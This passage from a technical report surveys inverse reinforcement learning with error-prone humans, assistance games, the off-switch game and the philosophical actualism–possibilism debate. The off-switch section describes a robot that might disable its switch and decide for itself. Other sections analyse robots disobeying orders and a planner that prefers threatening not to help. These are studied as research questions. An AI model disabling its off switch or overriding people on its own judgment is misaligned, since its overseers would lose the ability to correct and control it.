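where $Q^{\pi}$ is computed from a candidate reward. This is policy-value consistency, with the reward as the unknown. For a fixed policy, each action value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the requirement is a list of linear inequalities that a linear program can solve. It always has solutions, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore suggest picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

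A fallible person's policy is inconsistent under the true reward, so the condition rules out the true reward. Suppose the assistant knows every reward in the two-turn example except the prize $x$ for going right at $s_2$, which was 1 earlier. If it also knows that the person would toss a coin to choose a direction there, the only prize that fits is $x = -1$, the same as the reward for going left. The assistant would then mistake the person's error for indifference between left and right.

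### Three kinds of action value

Most later methods allow for mistakes by assuming that choices are noisy, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. They differ in which action values they use:

- The standard Boltzmann-rational model, as Skalse and Abate (2024) define it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the optimal value $Q^*$. The person may err now but chooses as if every later choice will be perfect.
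- The maximum causal entropy model uses the log-sum-exp value, which includes a bonus for randomness.
- Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use the value of the person's own policy, future errors included.

The choice of value function matters even if the person makes no mistake at $s_0$. Going left there gives a reward of 0.5, so someone who prefers left must expect no more than 0.5 from $s_2$. If they expect to act perfectly at $s_2$, its value is $\max(-1, x)$, so $x$ is at most 0.5. If they expect to toss a coin there, its value is $(x-1)/2$, so $x$ can be as high as 2.

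When the first choice is noisy too, going left no longer rules out any prize, but each model still has a largest prize at which left is at least as likely as right:

| $\beta$ | Optimal value | Entropy-regularised value | Value given own future errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −6.25 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The models lead to nearly the same inferences about someone who rarely errs, but very different ones about someone who often does. At $\beta = 0.2$, the entropy bonus raises the value of $s_2$ so much that the entropy model can explain a preference for left only if the prize is terrible. Skalse and Abate defend this model as a rough account of caution, such as choosing a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections one might miss. But the model gives no reason to avoid $s_2$, because the log-sum-exp value rises even when the added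 option is bad.

### What the assistant would get wrong

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 3, the person goes left, and the assistant could control both turns. If the assistant assumes that the person expects to play perfectly, it concludes that the prize is worth between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and lets the person go left. If it assumes that the person expects to toss a coin, it concludes that the prize is worth between 0 and 2, or 1 on average, and goes right twice.

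Either assumption does harm when it is wrong. If the person expects to toss a coin, the first assistant mistakes fear of an error for lack of interest and collects 0.5 when it could have averaged 1. The second assistant collects 0.25 on average, instead of a possible 0.5, when the person would have played perfectly.

An assistant that controls only the first move can avoid this problem. If the person correctly predicts how they will play later, going left shows that $Q^H(s_0,\text{right})$ is at most 0.5, whatever the prize, so the assistant should not interfere. The same holds if they overestimate how well they will play. They might gain from being sent right only if they underestimate it. An assistant that controls more turns needs to know more about the reward itself.

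### Procrastinators and people with false beliefs

The person may be wrong about what they will do at $s_2$. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this kind of mistake. Its simulated people choose noisily, take their own later choices into account, and may have false beliefs. Some also discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $d$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kd)$. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "sophisticated" person predicts that they will switch to the $100 when day 30 comes, while a "naive" one expects to still prefer the $110.

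In one example, a naive person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. From the first path, the model infers either that choices are very noisy or that the person is naive and slightly prefers the café. In another example, someone chooses doughnuts on two of three occasions. The model still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts.

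Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54% (with a margin of error of 7 points) inferred a preference for the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. A separate group of 120 gave clearer support, rating temptation as the best explanation when they knew the person had accurate information and had previously favoured the café. But agreement with human judges does not prove an inference right, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards of evaluation.

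### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

The restaurant model could separate preferences from errors partly because it allowed only a few kinds of error. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about someone whose rationality is unknown. Their argument has seven steps:

1. A person has a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases. The observer knows the policy completely, so watching for longer adds nothing.
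2. Every reward fits the policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.
3. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some fitting reward makes the shortfall at least half of the largest possible. To see this, take the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The observer's policy falls short by at least half of that gap, either on this reward or on its negative.
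4. A natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any fitting pair of planner and reward also generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. In another, they get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily collect it. In the last, they get −1 for doing what they do, and greedily seek the lowest reward.
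6. Reversing the sign of any reward and making the planner pursue the opposite gives the same policy and takes very little extra code. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish the true reward from its negative.
7. The true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

Steps 4 to 6 assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negation are short. Mindermann and Armstrong offer step 7 as a conjecture. They point out that biases are intricate (irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), that judgements of rationality vary between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behaviour. Step 6 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it alone means that an assistant could end up pursuing the opposite of what the person wants.

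The absurd pairs also have contradictory implications for overrides. Every override does harm if people want to do exactly what they do, makes no difference if they want nothing, and helps if they always do the wrong thing.

More data can resolve some other kinds of ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, under the entropy model, behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can identify the reward. This requires knowing the planner, because otherwise the absurd explanations can also fit behaviour in the new environments.

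People infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that machines need such assumptions too. An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), applies this point to the restaurant model, whose success is unsurprising because the model allowed six planners, none of them anti-rational. The argument therefore doesn't rule out inference with assumptions, and the practical question is which assumptions are safe.

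### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. With no further assumptions, the network found planners and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, but acting on those rewards earned about zero on average. Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a random reward would earn the same in their tasks.

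Shah and colleagues tried two ways around this. In one, the assistant knows the rewards for some tasks and uses them to learn a model of how the person plans, then keeps that model fixed while inferring the rewards for other tasks. In the other, the assistant assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planning model, a neural network, to plan perfectly, then adjusts both the model and the inferred rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

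In small grid worlds with simulated biases, both methods did better on average than assuming either perfect or Boltzmann-rational choice. This was mostly because, for each bias, they tended to do about as well as the better of those two assumptions. Inaccuracies in the network's planning also reduced their performance a lot.

Both assumptions are awkward for an assistant. Someone who needs help may be far from optimal. Rewards are known in games, but what is learned about a person's errors in chess applies to cooking or saving money only if the person uses the same planner for those tasks. Shah acknowledged to Filan that "the same planner" has no precise meaning. But he suggested that, in practice, a model of choice mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions higher ones.

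### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate prove a result much like this. They suppose that the assistant knows the person's policy exactly but assumes the wrong model of it, and ask when the inferred reward is still good enough to use in the same environment:

| Assumed model | Inferred reward has the right optimal policies if | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
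| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, except in a trivial task |
| Boltzmann-rational, using $Q^*$ | The person sometimes takes every action, and the likeliest in each state are the best under $Q^*$ | The person fits the model for some $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | The person fits the model at some level of noise |

An assistant that will hand back control needs the last column, because $V^H$ and $Q^H$ depend on how a reward ranks non-optimal policies.

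An assistant that assumes the wrong action values can also misjudge what a person wants. Suppose the true prize is 1 and a person with $\beta = 0.2$ foresees their own mistakes. This person goes right at $s_0$ only 48% of the time, although right is best under $Q^*$. Suppose also that the assistant knows $\beta$ and every reward except the one for going right at $s_0$, but assumes that the person uses $Q^*$. It can then explain the person's choices only by inferring a nonexistent penalty of about 0.8 for going right at $s_0$. It concludes that left is best, so even with control of both turns it gets 0.5 instead of 1.

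At $\beta = 1$, the person goes right 57% of the time and the invented penalty is only 0.24, so the inferred reward has the correct optimal policy. But an assistant that uses this reward to value a single override counts the person's later mistakes twice, once in the invented penalty and again when it averages over the person's choices at $s_2$. It values going right at 0.52 instead of 0.76. Going left is worth 0.5, so the advantage of going right shrinks from 0.26 to 0.02, and a small penalty on overrides would stop the assistant from helping.

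A wrong $\beta$ does less damage because it only rescales the inferred reward. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as the real ones. The ranking of actions stays the same, but overrides look twice as valuable relative to a fixed penalty for overriding.

Errors about the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose someone adds $K\left[\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)\right]$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $K$ is a constant and $\phi$ gives each state any number. With discount factor $\gamma$, these additions cancel along every path except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't affect behaviour and the assistant can't detect them. With a slightly different factor $\gamma'$, each move to $s'$ keeps an extra reward of $K(\gamma - \gamma')\phi(s')$. However close the two factors are, a large enough $K$ makes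 this bigger than the real reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce an inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases, and a method that prefers small rewards should avoid many of them.

Small errors in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred preference, because a person who slightly likes an outcome behaves almost the same as one who slightly dislikes it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows this only for rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

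Hyperbolic discounting can also mislead an assistant about what people want. In an example from Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on these successive steps, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so they go home. Under an ordinary model of optimal choice, this behaviour makes sense only if the person doesn't mind paying for a gym they don't use. An assistant using that model would renew the membership and never encourage exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, even if the assistant knows about the bias, it generally cannot identify the correct optimal policy for such people from their behaviour.

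### Informative mistakes and incomplete records

Mistakes can also help an observer. If a perfect player goes right at $s_0$, the assistant learns only that the prize is at least 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ who chooses by $Q^*$ goes right 62% of the time for a prize of 1 and 82% for a prize of 2, so the assistant can infer the size of the prize from how often the person goes right. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, discussed below, *Human irrationality* found that correctly modelled irrational behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. An assistant with the wrong model of the person loses this benefit and may make large errors.

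Giles and Chan found a similar pattern with simulated people who were still learning. In one example, two actions lead to an apple or a banana by chance, so the choices of someone who knows this reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who repeats an action after getting an apple, and switches after getting a banana, reveals a preference for apples. After 181 demonstrations in a grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer who wrongly assumed a fixed policy still gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Observers who allowed for learning usually did well, even when they had the details of the learning process wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* infers rewards with weaker assumptions about the learner than noisy optimality.

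A doctor's good decision can look like a mistake if it was based on something missing from the medical record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible alternative explanation to error, though the calculation alone cannot show which is correct.

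A single rate of error may also be too crude. When people compare answers from a language model, their judgements are more likely to be biased for some pairs than for others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each pair, so that judgements likely to be biased have less influence on the inferred reward.

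## Assistance games with a fallible person

The inference methods in the previous section assume the person acts alone while the assistant watches, but people usually know when they have help and may act differently because of it. An assistance game treats the two as players on one team. On each turn both take actions, which together determine the next state and a shared reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which represents their goal. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it sees what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to papers from 2014 and 2016, which used the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

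### A value that depends on the assistant's plan

Earlier sections took the person's policy as given, so $V^H$ depended only on the task and the person. In an assistance game, the value of a person's action also depends on how the assistant will respond to it.

Suppose in the two-turn example the person chooses at $s_0$ and the assistant chooses at $s_2$. One direction at $s_2$ still gives 1 and the other −1, but only the person knows which, and the assistant considers each direction equally likely to be the better one. If the assistant plans to toss a coin, going right at $s_0$ has an expected value of 0, so a rational person goes left and gets 0.5.

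If the assistant instead plans to go right at $s_2$, and the person knows this, going right at $s_0$ is worth 1 to someone whose prize is on the right and −1 to someone whose prize is on the left. The first person goes right and the second goes left, so the average return is 0.75. The assistant doesn't know at the start where the prize is, but at $s_2$ it can be sure the prize is on the right, because a person whose prize was on the left would not have gone there.

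### The generalised Bellman update

Malik and colleagues turn this dependence into a planning method. A plan $\sigma$ for the assistant consists of its current action $a^R$ and a further plan $\sigma'(a^H)$ for each action that the person might take. Given the plan, the person's action values are

$$Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H) = R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, V_{\sigma'(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

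(In the original version the reward depends only on the state, which makes no difference to the argument.) A rational person takes the best action, so

$$V_\sigma(s,\theta) = \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

For a fallible person, an average replaces the maximum:

$$V_\sigma(s,\theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H\!\left(a^H \mid Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\cdot)\right) Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

Here $\pi^H$ can be any rule that turns action values into choice probabilities, including the Boltzmann-rational one. The assistant works backwards from the last turn, computes these values for each goal, and chooses the plan with the highest average value, weighting each goal by its current probability. In the example, the plan to go right at $s_2$ is worth 0.75 with a rational person but 0.52 with a Boltzmann-rational person who has $\beta = 1$, because such a person sometimes takes the 0.5 when the prize is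 on the right and sometimes goes right when the prize is on the left.

The update also greatly reduces computation. An earlier method used a single planner to control both players. On each turn, the planner had to consider every way of assigning the person an action for each possible goal, combined with each action the assistant could take. With three actions per player and six goals, that makes $3^6 \times 3 = 2{,}187$ combinations. Malik and colleagues observe that the person knows the goal, so once the assistant's plan is fixed, the person's response to each goal follows from the values already computed. The planner then compares only the assistant's three actions.

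They prove that this shortcut still finds the best plan for a rational person. The proof relies on the person always choosing the action with the highest value, so it does not carry over to a noisy person. Suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ chooses between a good action worth 4 and a mistake, after which the assistant can either rescue the situation, for a total of 3, or do nothing, for a total of 0. If the person expects a rescue, they make the mistake 27% of the time and the average return is 3.73. If they expect none, they make it only 2% of the time and the average is 3.93. The best plan is therefore to threaten not to help. The algorithm misses this plan because it discards any later plan that is worse than another in every state. Its answer suits an assistant that cannot commit to harmful threats, and most users would probably want such an assistant.

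### Tasks without a last turn

Malik and colleagues also adapt an approximate planner, which computes values only for a sample of the beliefs the assistant might come to hold. They bound its error by arguing that each backward step is a contraction. In this argument, they treat the values at the next step as a fixed part of the state, which also fixes the person's choice probabilities.

A Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities change with those values, so the argument does not prove that the update has a single solution over an infinite horizon, and the update may have several. For example, the earlier task of stopping or carrying on had three solutions at $\gamma = 0.98$, and it is an assistance game with one possible goal and an assistant that has nothing to do. The error bound is also doubtful for a Boltzmann-rational person, even when the task has a last turn, because approximate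 values imply different choice probabilities from exact ones. Neither problem arises for a rational person, with or without a last turn.

### Cooking with a partner who signals

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a simulated kitchen. The person wants one of several recipes, and on each turn both players add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They receive 1 if they finish the right recipe and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients, the exact methods took the following times:

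| Possible recipes | Earlier method | Generalised update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the earlier method failed to finish within two hours and the new one took five seconds.

In the solutions, the person teaches the assistant. Someone who wants soup adds tomatoes first, because the sandwich doesn't need them. Someone who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. This would waste a turn if they were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that they don't want soup. A person who ignores the assistant's need to learn may start with an ingredient that both recipes share.

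The next experiment varied whether the simulated person signalled in this way, whether they were rational or Boltzmann-rational (noisy), and which kind of person the assistant expected. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the right recipe, with four recipes and three ingredients:

| Actual person | Expects signals, rational | Expects signals, noisy | Expects no signals, rational | Expects no signals, noisy |
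|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Signals, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| No signals, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| No signals, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour affected success much more than the assistant's model of it did. When a noisy person signalled, expecting the noise raised success by only one point. Expecting noise helped more when a noisy person did not signal, but the assistant trained for that person did worst with everyone else. Assuming noise by default is therefore not safe in this game, even though it sounds cautious.

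It is less certain whether real people signal. In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with an assistant that expected signals and with one that did not. Overall success was only marginally better with the assistant that expected signals ($p = 0.08$), but significantly better with five recipes, the hardest setting. Ten of the 12 preferred that assistant. The researchers had told participants which assistant expected to be taught, and each task lasted only two turns, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't know what their assistant expects.

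### Leaving a decision to a fallible person

An assistant that is unsure of the goal must also decide when to leave a choice to the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision. A robot can take an action worth $U$ to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

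Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows the action. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. A rational person allows exactly the actions with positive $U$, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, at least as much as acting at once or switching off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives both positive and negative $U$ some probability.

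For a fallible person, suppose $U$ is 1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise, and the person decides correctly with probability $c$. Deferring is then worth

$$qc - (1-q)(1-c) = q + c - 1,$$

while acting is worth $2q - 1$. If $q$ is above one half, the robot should therefore defer exactly when $c > q$, that is, when the person is more likely to be right about the action than the robot is. For a Boltzmann-rational person, $c = 1/(1+e^{-\beta})$:

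| Robot's choice | Expected value if 80% sure the action is good | Expected value if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Defer to a person with $\beta = 0$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Defer to a person with $\beta = 1$ | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Defer to a person with $\beta = 2$ | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Defer to a rational person | 0.80 | 0.60 |

(The original paper defines $\beta$ the other way round, so that 0 means rational.) A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

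Acting without asking is an override, so its value minus the value of deferring is an override gain, averaged over what the robot doesn't know. By overriding, the robot loses the benefit of the person's knowledge of $U$, whereas a chess assistant that replaces a weak player's move with a better one loses no information, because both sides see the whole board.

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu \ge 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over acting is

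$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\pi'(U)\right] - \mu\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(U)\right]\right).$$

The second term is what the robot would lose if the person switched it off at random, regardless of $U$. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's choice responds to $U$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann choices are typically unrealistic. It solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

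Designers could make a robot defer more by programming it to be less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this reduced the robot's value to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

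### When to disobey an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a series of orders. On each turn, the person orders an action and the robot either carries it out or takes a different one. Actions do not affect later states, so the robot's only difficulty is not knowing the reward.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that always obeying is the best policy if and only if the person is rational. Otherwise, a robot that infers the reward from past orders and acts on its best estimate can earn more reward, but only by sometimes disobeying. As its estimate improves, it eventually follows only the optimal orders. People who give noisier orders can benefit more from such a robot in the long run, but it learns more slowly from them.

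This assumes that the robot has the right list of things the person might care about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot that left some out disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

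They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that chooses the reward under which the orders so far are most probable should follow almost any first order, because nearly every order is best under some reward. The robot can obey for the first ten turns and count how many of those orders it would have refused had they come first. If it would have refused many, that suggests its model leaves something out, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

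### Inferring goals and biases together

These models take the person's kind of error as known, apart from its rate. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, let the assistant infer both the reward and the biases while it gives advice. Their simulated person first picks an action $a$ with Boltzmann-rational noise, then considers the advice $a'$ and switches to it with probability

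$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta_2\left[\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a)\right]\right)}.$$

The values $\hat Q$ are the person's own estimates, and the person may misunderstand the task. With $\beta_2 = 1$, a person who values their own choice at 4 accepts advice they value at 5 about 73% of the time, and advice they value at 2 only about 12% of the time. Adherence therefore depends on how good the advice looks to the person, whereas the adherence-aware model used one fixed level.

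The assistant keeps probabilities over the person's possible rewards and biases, and plans by simulating many possible people. It can therefore choose advice partly to learn from the person's response, since it learns nothing from advice that everyone would accept. In simulated day-trip planning and stock management, this led to higher rewards than first learning the person's reward and then acting in their place. Accounting for biases also helped. The method can separate rewards from biases only because the designer limits the possible biases in advance, which the impossibility results in the previous section show is necessary.

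Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, reverse the roles, so that the person can override the assistant. In their version of the doughnut-shop example, a car takes a person who discounts hyperbolically along the shortest route to the vegan restaurant they prefer, but the person takes the wheel near the doughnut shop. The person overrides an action $a$ if

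$$V_h(s) - Q_h(s,a) > c,$$

where $V_h$ and $Q_h$ are optimal values under the person's own way of discounting and $c$ is the effort of overriding. The rule assumes that the car will do what the person considers best from the next step on, so this person makes the very mistake about later behaviour that this report began with.

The assistant is a car that knows the person's goal but must learn their discounting and $c$, the effort of taking over. When $c$ was 0.2 or less, the simulated person always took over and ate the doughnut. When it was 0.4 or more, the car could use the shortest route. For values in between, the car tried the shortest route, the person overrode it, and the car learned to take a detour two steps longer that avoided the shop. The person accepted the detour because saving two steps was not worth the effort of taking over.

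In a second task, the person overestimated how often certain moves would fail, and the assistant worked out this bias within about ten steps. When Çelikok and colleagues swapped the two models, giving the assistant the false belief, it learned a better policy from the person's overrides. They warn that persuasion is harder when the person and the assistant disagree about the current state. For example, a rover with good sensors can identify valuable rocks from a distance, but an operator who distrusts the sensors will block it from collecting them. Repeating the measurements to convince the operator may take longer than driving to every rock.

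This work generalises *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017), in which the assistant already knows both the reward and the person's false beliefs about how actions change the state. The assistant announces a policy, and the person responds in the way they believe is best. An assistant that accounts for the person's false beliefs never does worse than one that assumes those beliefs are correct. But unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, there may be no policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point. Finding the best policy to announce is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

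### AssistanceZero and the choice of a human model

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only about 20 possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant cannot see the design. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect change subtracts 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

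To train an assistant, they first needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with them. The first column below measures how badly each model predicted the actions of people building alone, so lower is better. The other two give the share of the house completed without help:

| Model of the person | Prediction error | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
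|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Trained for reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behavioural clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone combined with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone was the best predictor of single actions, but its small errors accumulated and it built far too slowly, so an assistant that relied on it would underestimate $V^H$. The models trained for reward built too fast, so an assistant that relied on them would overestimate it. The combined model, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those to which the clone assigns high probability, came close on both action prediction and building speed. Assistants trained with models of this type worked best across the full range of simulated people, and those trained with the two reward-based models worked worst.

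The simulated person follows a fixed policy. They react to what the assistant has built but, unlike the person in the update by Malik and colleagues, do not anticipate the assistant's plan. This makes the problem easier, because the person becomes part of the environment. AssistanceZero, the training method, uses one neural network to predict the house, the person's next action and the future reward, and then searches ahead with these predictions. The reward prediction is trained on games that the simulated person and the assistant play together, so it estimates the value of their combined policy.

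When the combined model played the person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3% and reduced the person's actions by about four. The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero, because the imitator learned from only nine sessions with a human helper.

Sixteen people then built a house under several conditions: alone, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

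Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the goal may change each round and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. They give both players efficient learning algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The person must work out a joint strategy from all past goals, play their own half of it, and change strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The guarantee does not cover a person who makes mistakes in these steps.

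## Whether an assistant should plan around a person's mistakes

Moral philosophers have long argued over whether people should take their own future failings into account when they decide what to do. In a case that Jackson and Pargetter made famous in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the next best is that he declines and someone else writes it. The worst is that he accepts and writes nothing. He is able to write the review, but he never would write it if he accepted.

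Actualists say he should decline, because they judge an act by what would happen if he did it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. In the terms used for assistants, actualists rank his first act by $Q^H$ and possibilists rank it by $Q^*$.

### The arguments on each side

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* sets out the main arguments. Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty merely because he is disposed to neglect it. In a harsher example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

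Actualists reply that following possibilism can lead to the worst outcome. Even if someone would die because the review was never written, possibilism would still imply that Procrastinate should accept. Possibilism also seems to be bad practical advice. Suppose Smith would benefit from a flight but is afraid of flying and would not board the plane. Possibilism seems to imply that Smith should buy the ticket anyway, which would waste the money. Possibilists answer that Smith has an unconditional obligation to buy the ticket and board, and a conditional obligation not to buy it given that Smith won't board.

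Actualism also has a consistency problem. Accepting and then writing would have a better result than declining, so the professor apparently ought to do that too, and he cannot do both. Jackson and Pargetter accept both obligations. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation that the professor should decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to. Holly Goldman's earlier version of actualism avoids the conflict by judging one act at a time, much as an assistant with one override compares $Q^H$ for the actions available now.

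Securitism is an intermediate view, on which what a person should do depends on which courses of action they can secure by what they intend now. Procrastinate should accept if a firm decision today would lead him to write the review, and decline if he would fail whatever he decided today.

| View | Later acts assumed when judging the first one | Closest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
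| Possibilism | The best the person could do | $Q^*$ |
| Actualism | What the person would do | $Q^H$ |
| Securitism | What the person would do after forming the best intention available now | The best plan the person would carry through |

Critics say that securitism still excuses people whose faults are so firm that no present intention could overcome them. Other philosophers distinguish two kinds of obligation. Goldman's later theory has a primary obligation to do the best one can secure and a secondary one that takes one's character as given. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, also defend views with two moral "oughts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus.

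Most of this literature assumes that there is a definite fact about what a person would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a view for people whose free choices are not settled in advance. A value function doesn't assume such a fact either, because it averages over what the person might do.

### Advising someone else

The dispute is about an agent's own later choices, and an assistant doesn't make the choices of the person it helps. Possibilists can therefore agree that a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline. The friend also ought to do the best they can, but they can't write the review for him. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

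An assistant that controls only one move is in the friend's position, so actualists and possibilists can both accept that it should rank actions by $Q^H$. Possibilism does not justify advice that assumes someone else will play perfectly.

The dispute returns when the assistant will act again. In the two-turn example, an assistant could send the person right at $s_0$ and intend to override again at $s_2$. If its designers have programmed it to stay silent at $s_2$, it repeats Procrastinate's mistake by counting on the second override. But the designers can change the program, so they should not treat the assistant's later silence as fixed.

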